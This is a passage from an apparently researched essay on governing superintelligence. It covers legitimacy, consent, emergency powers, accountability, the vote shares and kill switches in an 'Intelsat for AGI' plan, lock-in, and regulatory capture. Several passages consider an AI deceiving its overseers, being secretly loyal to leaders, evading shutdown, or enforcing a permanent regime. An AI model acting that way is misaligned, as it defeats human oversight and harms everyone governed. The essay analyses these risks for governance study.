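The subsidiarity problem is that a very capable authority would be hard to confine to its original job. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are vague, too. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the authority's limits, but existing checks of this kind are fairly weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike. The European Commission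 withdrew the proposal, but attributed this to a lack of support among governments.

The resilience problem is that everyone would depend on one system. Several superintelligent systems with different goals could check one another, but this would make the authority less centralised. Rost still thinks better institutions might solve both problems.

The legitimacy problem is harder if people cannot understand the AI's reasoning even in principle. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy, such as that of COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes. People could have understood its method, but the developer kept it a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider the program's scores, with warnings about its limitations. If superintelligent reasoning turned out to be only hard to inspect, better tools might solve the problem,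 and Rost accepts that the finding on legitimacy would then change.

Non-domination needs new theory because Pettit's remedy is to give citizens more control, and they might never be able to control something so much more capable than they are. Rost claims more broadly that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. When this is true, one safeguard can fail while others still work. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. These safeguards fail together if overseers can't judge what an AI is doing, because then they can't assess its reasons, sanction it sensibly or contest its decisions.

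Rost acknowledges the objection that the AI was always likely to fail these tests, because they come mostly from democratic theory and the AI is by definition beyond human abilities. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them. Greater ability also doesn't prove that a superintelligence's reasons would be incomprehensible, because people can often give a simpler explanation for a conclusion than the reasoning that led them to it.

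Of the four designs for a single authority, only the AI Nanny would put an AI in charge. If humans rule with an AI's help, the problems of subsidiarity and resilience remain, because they come from giving one body too much work and power. Domination also remains a problem, but the gap in power now comes from who controls the AI. Giving other people comparable AI could close that gap without any new theory, but the authority would lose its monopoly.

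Only an AI ruler would create a permanent gap in understanding between the ruler and everyone else. Human rulers can give reasons that other humans understand, unless their only reason for a policy is that the AI recommended it. But human rulers might be greedy or cruel, which Rost rules out for the AI by assuming it means well.

### Whose consent counts

If consent matters, somebody has to decide which people to ask. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global vote. It doubts that a global vote is feasible, since the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and it thinks pressure for one might make the United States more likely to build AGI alone. These are serious practical reasons, but they don't give the coalition a right to rule the people it leaves out.

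Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by a factor of 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it by a factor of only about ten. The eight likely members it lists have about 750 million people, or 9% of the world's population. But by the same reasoning, the coalition could disenfranchise 90% of its own citizens while losing little moral diversity. Forethought's measure may be reasonable for moral diversity, but it can't settle what a country owes the people it rules.

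Its most controversial argument is that a global vote might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of military or strong-leader rule for their own country, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. The data apparently come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's median across all 24 countries was also 31%, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

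Forethought probably got 64% by weighting countries by population. That makes sense for a vote in which everyone counts equally, but it makes the result depend heavily on India, which has about 42% of these countries' population. India contributes roughly 35 of the 64 percentage points (0.42 × 85). Without India, the figure would be about 49%. The survey also left out China, which would have about a sixth of the votes in a world election.

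The likely members don't all have more democratic attitudes either. The Independent reports that support was 32% in the United States and 37% in Britain, both above the 24-country median. The United States would have 52% of the votes under MacAskill's plan, and Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) describes a recent rise in support for such leaders among Republicans.

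Pew asked people about governing their own country, not the world. An Indian who would like a strong Indian leader might be horrified to be ruled by a strong Chinese or American one. Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy?* also explains that many people like both democracy and strong leaders. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, almost nobody suggested replacing it. The idea was most common in Greece, Israel and Spain, where 1% suggested it.

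The survey gives Forethought some support. Pew found that authoritarian government was more popular in countries where fewer people valued free opposition parties. In Indonesia, 47% of people thought it important that such parties could operate freely, compared with 93% in Sweden. A global electorate might therefore be slower to defend checks on power. But the survey is weak evidence that these voters would choose a world dictator, and it gives no reason to think the excluded countries have less right to a say.

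Those countries may have more at stake than the members. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues) predicts that the effects of advanced AI will fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak institutions, although richer countries are building most of it. Poorer countries also have reasons to distrust the coalition's leader, the United States. According to Democracy Without Borders, opinion of the United States fell by 11 points in a year, and it is now among the most negatively viewed countries in the world. Even a coalition with a good moral claim might have trouble persuading outsiders of it.

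Many people seem open to a world government. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021 for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* International majorities rejected world government only when the survey didn't specify what kind and the researchers weighted countries equally. Large majorities in various countries supported a democratic world government for problems such as climate change, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*. However, it is much easier to support this idea in a survey than to accept a real government that has a superintelligence.

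In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes representing people without a world election, through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. An assembly of 1,000 members that matched the world's population would include about 42 Americans. Its members could study the subject before deciding, which most voters have no time to do. But they would speak for billions of people who never chose them, and the assembly would need US cooperation as much as a global vote would.

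Any system also has to cope with population growth. If everyone had one vote and a country could create digital people by the million, it could win elections by copying its supporters. Forethought would give each country a fixed share of votes based on its size, but admits that they could become very unfair as populations changed. Fixed shares between countries would not stop factions inside a member democracy from copying their supporters, a possibility that a reader named Ebenezer Dukakis raised in a reply to the forum version, MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026).

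### Emergency and the argument for acting alone

An emergency can justify things that would otherwise be wrong. A stranger may break down your door if your house is on fire, but may not stay once the fire is out. In emergencies, the Roman Republic gave a dictator full powers for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. As dictator in 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned.

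Rost attributes this success partly to the other Romans, who expected the dictator to leave and could make him regret staying. Superintelligence might free a ruler from such pressure. The emergency might also never end, because someone could always build a dangerous rival AI. An authority that ruled only because of an emergency would then always have an excuse to stay in power, especially if it also decided whether the danger had passed.

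Bostrom and colleagues think the world may need a way to act quickly. If nothing less would prevent a catastrophe, they want it to be possible to create a singleton, impose intensive global surveillance or suppress dangerous technology. Governments usually take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that much time.

Some alignment researchers would prefer a competent international effort, but think that if none exists, whoever can prevent extinction may have to do it alone. They argue that asking everyone's permission would be of little use if people died before they could answer. Most of those who make this argument want the group only to stop the immediate danger, then leave humanity's future to a process that allows morality to improve. Making one era's values permanent would also preserve its moral errors, as it would have preserved slavery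 if the ancient Romans had done it.

They also hope that a group able to solve alignment would be sensible enough to give up its power. This seems optimistic, because solving a technical problem requires different qualities from surrendering control of the world. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Their argument is suspiciously convenient for them, even if it is sincere.

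Other writers compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and which the wisest characters refuse to take even for good purposes. They argue that when a project becomes strong enough to take over the world, it suddenly disempowers every other country, organisation and person, and that this wrongs them even if they like what it does next. Their argument is close to Pettit's, but they also object to the way the project gains power. If it persuaded others to share its values, or got rich by selling them useful things, they could at least refuse.

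On this view, an international coalition would be better but could still be illegitimate if citizens had not agreed to it. In a fast intelligence explosion there might be no time to ask them, and a project cannot assume that they would agree. In five American polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

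Some supporters of the One Ring argument accept that such a project might be the least bad option, but would trust its leaders more if those leaders recognised that they were doing something wrong and had searched hard for alternatives. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much evidence a group needs before it acts. If extinction were nearly certain and one action would prevent it, few people would insist on a vote first.

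Real groups would be much less certain, and several might be in a position to act. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must seize control. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will make this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most mistaken group can decide for everyone. Each group could reduce the risk by treating the others' restraint as evidence against acting and getting independent outsiders to check its reasoning.

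Larger actions also need stronger justification. A group that disabled one dangerous data centre and then published its evidence would need much less justification than one that kept control of every data centre in the world.

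## Who could check, correct or replace it

An authority with a good claim to rule could still make terrible decisions or be captured. Other people would then have to find out, stop it, and perhaps replace it.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two ways to restrain power. Checks and balances prevent an official from acting without someone else's agreement, while accountability works afterwards, when others judge what the official did and impose a penalty if it was wrong. In the United States, the president's veto over new laws is a check, and impeachment is a form of accountability.

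### Which kinds of accountability would survive

Accountability requires an agreed standard, information about whether the powerful have met it, and a penalty if they haven't. People also have to agree on who may impose the penalty. Officials at the World Bank think they answer to the governments that gave them their powers, but campaigners think the Bank should answer to the poor people its projects affect. The founders of an authority over superintelligence would probably want it to answer to them, but most of the world's population would have good reason to want it to answer to everyone it affects.

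Grant and Keohane identify seven kinds of accountability in world politics. Most of them would weaken or disappear if a single authority controlled the strongest AI.

| Kind | Who imposes the penalty | If the authority controls the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | Superiors dismiss or demote staff | Survives for staff, but not for the people at the top |
| **Supervisory** | Member states restrict the body or replace its head | Lasts while members can enforce their decisions |
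| **Fiscal** | Funders withhold money | Ends once the AI earns enough to cover its costs |
| **Legal** | Courts limit its powers or convict officials | Lasts while somebody can enforce a judgment |
| **Market** | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Mostly ends, because nobody else sells superintelligence |
| **Peer** | Similar organisations refuse to cooperate | Ends, because it has no peers |
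| **Reputational** | The public and other organisations think less of it | Survives only if it needs or wants their approval |

Grant and Keohane argue that international organisations are more accountable than their critics think, because they depend on governments for money and permission. The World Bank has a board of government representatives, and an inspection panel checks whether staff follow the bank's policies. Very powerful states are much harder to restrain from outside. Usually only pressure from other states and the risk to their reputation can restrain them, and these failed to stop the American attack on Iraq in 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to deny it legitimacy.

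An authority over superintelligence might start out answerable to its members, like the World Bank, and become less accountable than the United States once it no longer needed them. In seventeenth-century England, Parliament gained power partly because it controlled the government's money. An authority that sold the work of a superintelligence would not need taxes, so to keep that kind of control, its members might want all the revenue to go to them first.

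Overseers would also have trouble getting reliable information. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink in the North Atlantic contained 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this was far too high, and an independent certification body with the expertise to check the claim broadly confirmed Shell's own estimate. If the authority had the only superintelligence, perhaps nobody else could check its claims. Its overseers could ask to use the same AI on computers they controlled, but they would need some assurance that the authority had not trained it to deceive them.

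Accountability can also make an institution too cautious. After campaigners attacked the World Bank for building big dams, it became reluctant to build more, even where a dam might do a lot of good. An authority that feared criticism might similarly withhold a useful medicine, because people would blame it for the side effects but not for the deaths the medicine would have prevented.

Some checks could operate inside the authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes several for a project run by the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, and an employee with a safety concern could stay anonymous while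 a representative argued the case.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also copy an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would help leaders who wanted to hear bad news, but it would be much less useful if the leaders were the problem. The board would have its own legal powers, but a president who could safely defy Congress could defy the board too.

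### Who could outvote whom

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" relies heavily on checks set up in advance. The United States would hold 52% of the shares in the project, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to compete, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

Each share normally carries one vote, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought counts the AI's values, its release, enforcement and changes to the treaty as major decisions.

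The United States would have a veto over all of these, because everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes. It could therefore block any attempt to enforce the rules against itself, which is what Baruch wanted to prevent in 1946.

The founders together have 67%, barely more than the required 66.7%. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 shares equally, each would have slightly less than two. Losing one of these founders would reduce the total to 65.1%, and the United States would then need votes from countries outside the founding group.

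Any four founders could also block a major decision, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it. On an equal division, four of the smaller founders would have 7.5% of the votes. Canada, New Zealand, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop the United States from changing the AI's values even if every other country supported the change.

But they could only block decisions on the list. The list includes deploying a model, but it is less clear whether that covers using the model inside the project. If internal use counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could decide alone how many copies of the AI work on weapons research.

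A more serious weakness of the two-thirds rule is that companies and individuals can buy shares but don't get votes, so every share they buy increases the American proportion of the votes. The United States has 52 of the 100 shares. If companies bought 22, it would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two thirds. If they bought all 23 shares on offer, it would have 67.5% and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

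The same problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell the 23 shares in stages. Before the first sale, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 owned shares, which would again give it 67.5% of the votes unless the treaty counted unsold shares.

Only the rule about six founders would then restrain the United States, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves it out. Under that draft, the United States could change the treaty alone once 22 shares carried no vote. This is probably an oversight in a document that MacAskill calls work in progress. It would be easy to fix by adding the founders' rule and limiting the United States to 52% of the votes, whoever owned the other shares.

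The original Intelsat had a simpler rule. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, such as budgets and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

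### Shared switches and divided keys

Votes matter only if the losing side accepts the result. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI.

As one safeguard, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill includes this only if it is technically feasible, but cryptographers already know how to divide a key this way.

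Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each founder a different point on the line. Any two founders can combine their points, draw the line and read off the 7. One founder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

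This would stop the United States from secretly copying a stored model, and a spy would have to steal six parts. However, with any method currently practical for large models, a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Once six founders had agreed to run the model, whoever controlled the computers might be able to copy it.

The other safeguard is a set of kill switches for a model that is already running. Leaders of all nine founding countries could use them to shut down the project's data centres. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so if American soldiers seized the American data centres and disconnected the switches there, the other founders could still shut down the rest.

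These safeguards might not be enough. A superintelligence with half its computers could still be far more capable than anything its opponents had, and it might warn the American government before they tried to shut it down. The government could also hire the project's engineers to train a new model without needing anyone's key. The safeguards would be most useful early on, when a shutdown would leave the United States with soldiers and engineers but no superintelligence.

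The founders would also have to decide how many of them it would take to shut the project down. If any one could do it, the United States would have to win over or threaten all eight of the others to be safe from a shutdown. But a single government could then close the project by mistake or threaten to close it to get its way. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

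If three governments had to act together, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would fall below 0.01% if their errors were independent. They would not be fully independent, since the same false intelligence report could alarm several governments at once. Requiring three would also mean that the United States could prevent a shutdown by neutralising only six of the other eight.

Neither safeguard protects outsiders from the founders. Grant and Keohane warn that officials from different governments restrain one another only if their interests differ, and may collude otherwise. Nine rich democracies could easily agree to keep most of the profits, even if they might never agree to make an American president ruler of the world.

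### What happened when Intelsat's first term ended

With a time limit, the authority's power ends unless others renew it, so no one has to prove that it has done something wrong. The original Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because a dominant country accepted a temporary arrangement and later gave up much of its control.

According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite network on its own. It had a large technological lead, and Comsat, the private company it had created for the purpose, had ordered the first satellite before other countries signed. But the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that would win friends in poorer countries. In 1964 it got a favorable interim agreement, with Comsat as manager, in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later.

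Talks began in February 1969, and a committee first reduced the number of competing proposals. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise that became the basis of the agreement. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% no matter how much the United States used the system, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

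Both sides gained. The other members got more votes and an organisation no longer run by an American company. The United States had already made the early decisions it cared about most, including the choice to use satellites that stay above one point on Earth. Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The reasons this worked are less encouraging for superintelligence. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Even so, it tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The United States also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and to approve radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote.

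Superintelligence might widen the American lead during the interim period, and the United States might need other countries less each year. Forethought concedes that the country might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. A government that expected to be much stronger in five years would have little reason to fear the negotiations, because it could refuse any proposal it disliked.

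The deadline is also uncertain, because MacAskill's five-year limit would start when AGI arrived, and an expert committee could decide when that was. If AGI arrived in 2030 but the committee did not recognise it until 2038, the deadline would move from 2035 to 2043. Even if the committee was prompt, negotiators would have little time to spare, since members of the original Intelsat took more than two years to agree on a text and almost two more to bring it into force.

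The draft treaty also has no provision for the deadline passing without an agreement. If the interim terms simply continue, the United States benefits from delay. If the founders' consent to run the model expires instead, and the computers stop without it, everyone has a reason to negotiate. That rule would depend on the switches and keys still working by then.

The AI itself might help check the authority. MacAskill wants the founders to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and they could also train it to refuse orders from anyone whose term had ended. If the AI ran the army, that refusal would be a much better safeguard than a written promise to step down. But outsiders would have to verify the training, because the AI could be secretly loyal to the leaders it was supposed to restrain.

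Competition eventually changed Intelsat more than the 1973 agreement did. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. The intergovernmental organisation that remains, ITSO, has 149 member states (ITSO, 2025). An authority with a monopoly on superintelligence would have no such competitors, because part of its purpose would be to prevent them.

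### How bad regimes have ended

If formal limits fail, people have to rely on whatever has ended bad governments in the past. Foreign armies have ended some of the worst, but a single authority with superintelligence would face no foreign armies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war, and a Vietnamese invasion overthrew Pol Pot's government in Cambodia in 1979.

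People have also escaped bad governments by leaving. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and their government opened the Berlin Wall that November. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. If separate countries still existed under an authority over superintelligence, people could escape a cruel national government, but they could not move beyond the authority's reach.

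Some regimes have softened after a dictator died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China live fairly normal lives after Mao. A single authority would still have to replace its leaders when they died, unless they found a way to stop ageing, copied their minds into computers, or trained an AI to rule as they would. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a hypothetical Stalin who could fill the government, police and army with copies of himself.

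Revolts and defections often go together. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. A world government with human soldiers could also lose their loyalty, so centralisation alone would not prevent this. Robot soldiers and constant surveillance could prevent both revolts and defections, in one country or worldwide. Forethought adds that a future ruler might not need surveillance, because most of the population could be digital minds designed to approve of the regime.

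A single authority therefore removes two escapes by its nature, foreign rivals and emigration, and superintelligence could remove the other three. An authority that banned superintelligence, such as the one in the 2025 draft agreement, would leave most of these escapes open, because its officials would grow old, its inspectors could resign, and its members would keep their own armies.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks foreign rivals can weaken a totalitarian regime without invading it. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he excerpts on Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime lasts if each generation of leaders chooses successors who share its beliefs. But a country that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from abroad, or it falls behind, and what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because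 there would be no freer country to compete with or learn from.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. On Econlib (2008), he warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create such a government, which might be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He admits that his estimate involves a lot of guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the threat.

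Herb Kahler, a reader who replied to the 2005 post, pointed out that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to blame. The dictator would therefore lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that any world government would become totalitarian, but an authority over superintelligence could still cite the danger of a secret rival AI.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a tyranny could be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world and eliminating all competition, resistance and change. But all of those states had human soldiers and mortal leaders, so their failures are weak evidence about a regime that needed neither.

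### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

The most detailed argument that such an authority could be permanent is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider a feature of society locked in once only a few of the many ways it could have turned out in the long run remain likely. A society could therefore lock in its basic values while its laws and leaders continued to change.

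As Forethought summarises the argument, a dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI to have the goal of enforcing it. The power would then put the AGI in command of the police and army, or build every robot soldier to obey the same constitution. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that surviving copies could replace any that were lost. If five copies each had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all five that year would be one in ten billion.

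The AGI might change as it learned, so the regime would also keep the original version and occasionally run it to check the newer ones. Forethought compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Human institutions have never been able to do this. A court can read what the founders wrote, but the judges who interpret it have different values.

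The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it becomes less useful as people have to keep modifying it over time. Hanson also doubts that any one power could take over the world unless AI progress were extremely sudden.

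The comparison with companies is weak, because a world regime run by identical AGIs would have neither the staff turnover nor the competitors that make companies change. The comparison with software is better, because an AGI from 2040 might not understand the world of 2400 well enough to judge whether its successors were following the constitution. If it first studied the intervening centuries, it might change its mind too. Even with perfect copies of the original AGI, the regime would still need someone to apply old values to new situations.

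Even some people who take lock-in seriously consider the case incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its argument that this century could determine the very long-run future, and calls its earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

A regime might not need a permanent way to keep power at the start. Forethought describes a government that can stay in power for only ten years but uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

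Whether a single government could last forever depends on how its chance of failure changes over time. Suppose its first period in power lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If it has a 10% chance of failing in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten (0.9¹⁰), which total 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Forethought's argument depends on the regime getting better at holding power faster than new threats arise. Hanson's examples suggest that new threats could keep appearing, but a regime with superintelligence might foresee many of them.

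The same method that would lock in a dictatorship could also lock in checks on an authority, such as term limits, free elections or a ban on secret loyalties. MacAskill argues that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this is itself a danger. If he is right, countries might do better to keep several independent powers and accept that their values will change. But competition would then decide which values survive, and those values might not be good.

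### How much recovery matters

The worst outcome for an authority is permanent capture. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within 500 years, it is over 99%.

If a captured authority has a 5% chance of recovering each year, a capture lasts 20 years on average, while a free authority stays free for an average of 100 years. In the long run, the authority is captured for 20 of every 120 years, or about a sixth of the time. The long-run share of time spent captured is *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*), where *c* is the yearly chance of capture and *r* is the yearly chance of recovery.

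| Yearly chance of recovery | Long-run share of time captured, if 1% are captured each year |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 100% |
| **0.1%** | 91% |
| **1%** | 50% |
| **5%** | 17% |
| **10%** | 9% |

In the long run, halving the chance of capture from 1% to 0.5% or doubling the chance of recovery from 5% to 10% would each reduce the share of time spent captured to 9%. But if recovery is impossible, making capture less likely only delays it. A designer who cares about the distant future should therefore be very reluctant to accept a safeguard that makes capture less likely but recovery impossible.

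All these rates are invented. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years is about one chance in 19,500 each year if the risk is constant, which is far below 1%. But he was estimating the chance of a totalitarian world government starting from a world without a world government, and an authority that already controlled superintelligence would have completed the hardest step toward one.

The chance of recovery would also probably fall over time, because a captured authority would use its time to remove opponents and strengthen its hold. Suppose the chance starts at 5% a year and halves every decade. The yearly chance would be about 3.5% after five years and about one in 20 million after 200 years, when Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to give up power. Only about half of captured authorities would ever recover, and roughly four fifths of those would do so within 20 years.

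## How outside interests and insiders could capture it

Outsiders such as contractors, chipmakers or drug companies might gradually bend the authority's decisions in their favour, or someone inside might take control of its AI. Economists and political scientists have studied capture by outsiders for decades, mostly in ordinary regulators. Nobody has yet used advanced AI to capture a government, so arguments about insiders rely on past coups and on guesses about the technology.

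### Why small groups beat large ones

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article became the best-known statement of the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

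One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 per American. An oil company stood to gain millions, so it had good reason to hire lobbyists and remember which politicians had helped. A driver could easily have spent $25 worth of time learning how the limit worked. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would make ten determined enemies, while most of the voters who benefited would never notice.

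Small groups also find it easier to organise. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces this part of Stigler's theory to the economist Mancur Olson. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing, so in a large group most people leave the work to others. This is harder to do in a group of, say, five companies, because the others can see who hasn't paid.

Superintelligence could make the imbalance much larger. Suppose the authority lets only eight companies sell the products its AI invents, and this costs each of eight billion people an extra $1 a year. Each company gains $1 billion a year, so it could sensibly spend hundreds of millions a year to keep the arrangement. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon trying to end it to save $1 a year.

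Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. An authority with a monopoly on superintelligence would control entry to every industry where companies needed it to compete, so its licences might be worth more than any favour a government has ever been able to grant.

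Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks if farmers owned many trucks, if the roads were good, and if the railways mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks competed less. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, and so didn't compete with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more.

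The Texas and Louisiana rule is hard to explain except as a favour to the railways. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because a government that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. Stigler also tested when states began to license various occupations, but he admitted that those results were not robust. Another essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of Stigler's article, the first being that he overclaims. His theory explains why capture is a constant danger, but not why some regulators resist it.

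He also remarked briefly that a party with a monopoly on government might collect most of the benefits of regulation for itself. Voters can normally replace a party that demands too much for its favours. If nobody could replace the authority, its officials could demand most of the extra $1 billion from each of the eight companies, and companies that began by capturing the officials might end up working for the officials' benefit.

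### Capture without bribes

Regulators need experts, and the industry they regulate usually employs most of them. Under the 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence, inspectors would have to understand how developers train advanced AI. Few researchers do, so many inspectors would be judging former colleagues, and some would hope to work with them again.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe "cultural capture", in which repeated contact can lead regulators to think like the industry until they can hardly imagine another approach. The regulators may not notice it happening. Companies can also gain influence by supplying information. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would hire contractors to build its AI, so its managers might learn what the AI could do mainly from the companies they were paying. A contractor could influence them without lying, by choosing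 which tests to run and which results to put on the first page.

Carpenter and Moss nonetheless think people allege capture far too easily. They want an accuser to show three things:

- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that somebody could prove the claim wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

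A company's motive or profits don't prove that it captured a regulator. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only a prediction, not evidence that the commission came to take that view.

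Their standard is a good one for accusations, but they accept that it will miss some real cases. It would miss more in a secretive authority, where outsiders could not see who had lobbied whom. Missing a case there would also do more harm. Passengers pay too much for a few decades if nobody notices that an airline regulator has been favouring the airlines, but the capture of an authority over superintelligence might become permanent if it went unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to require proof before accusing the authority's officials, but not before banning them from taking jobs with its contractors.

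Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which doesn't. For most agencies, the distinction is useful because it shows that a flawed regulator may be worth keeping. But an authority that prevented human extinction could sell every new medicine to the highest bidder and still be only weakly captured. The more dangerous the world would be without the authority, the more its captors could take before people would be better off abolishing it.

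### The influence of AI companies

Stigler worried mostly about industries that use regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common danger in recent decades is "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Both could happen in AI. A leading company might want licences that its smaller rivals can't afford, or might oppose licensing altogether.

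Experts on AI policy seem more worried about weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and most of their concern was about capture that left the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help show where to look for capture, but they record what experts believe and would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

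The White House agreement of September 2026 is a more concrete case. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, which suits the companies. But the Trump administration opposed stricter rules for its own reasons, so the companies may have got what they wanted without capturing anyone. To show corrosive capture, an investigator would need evidence that the government had planned something stronger and that the companies had talked officials out of it.

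### The Atomic Energy Commission

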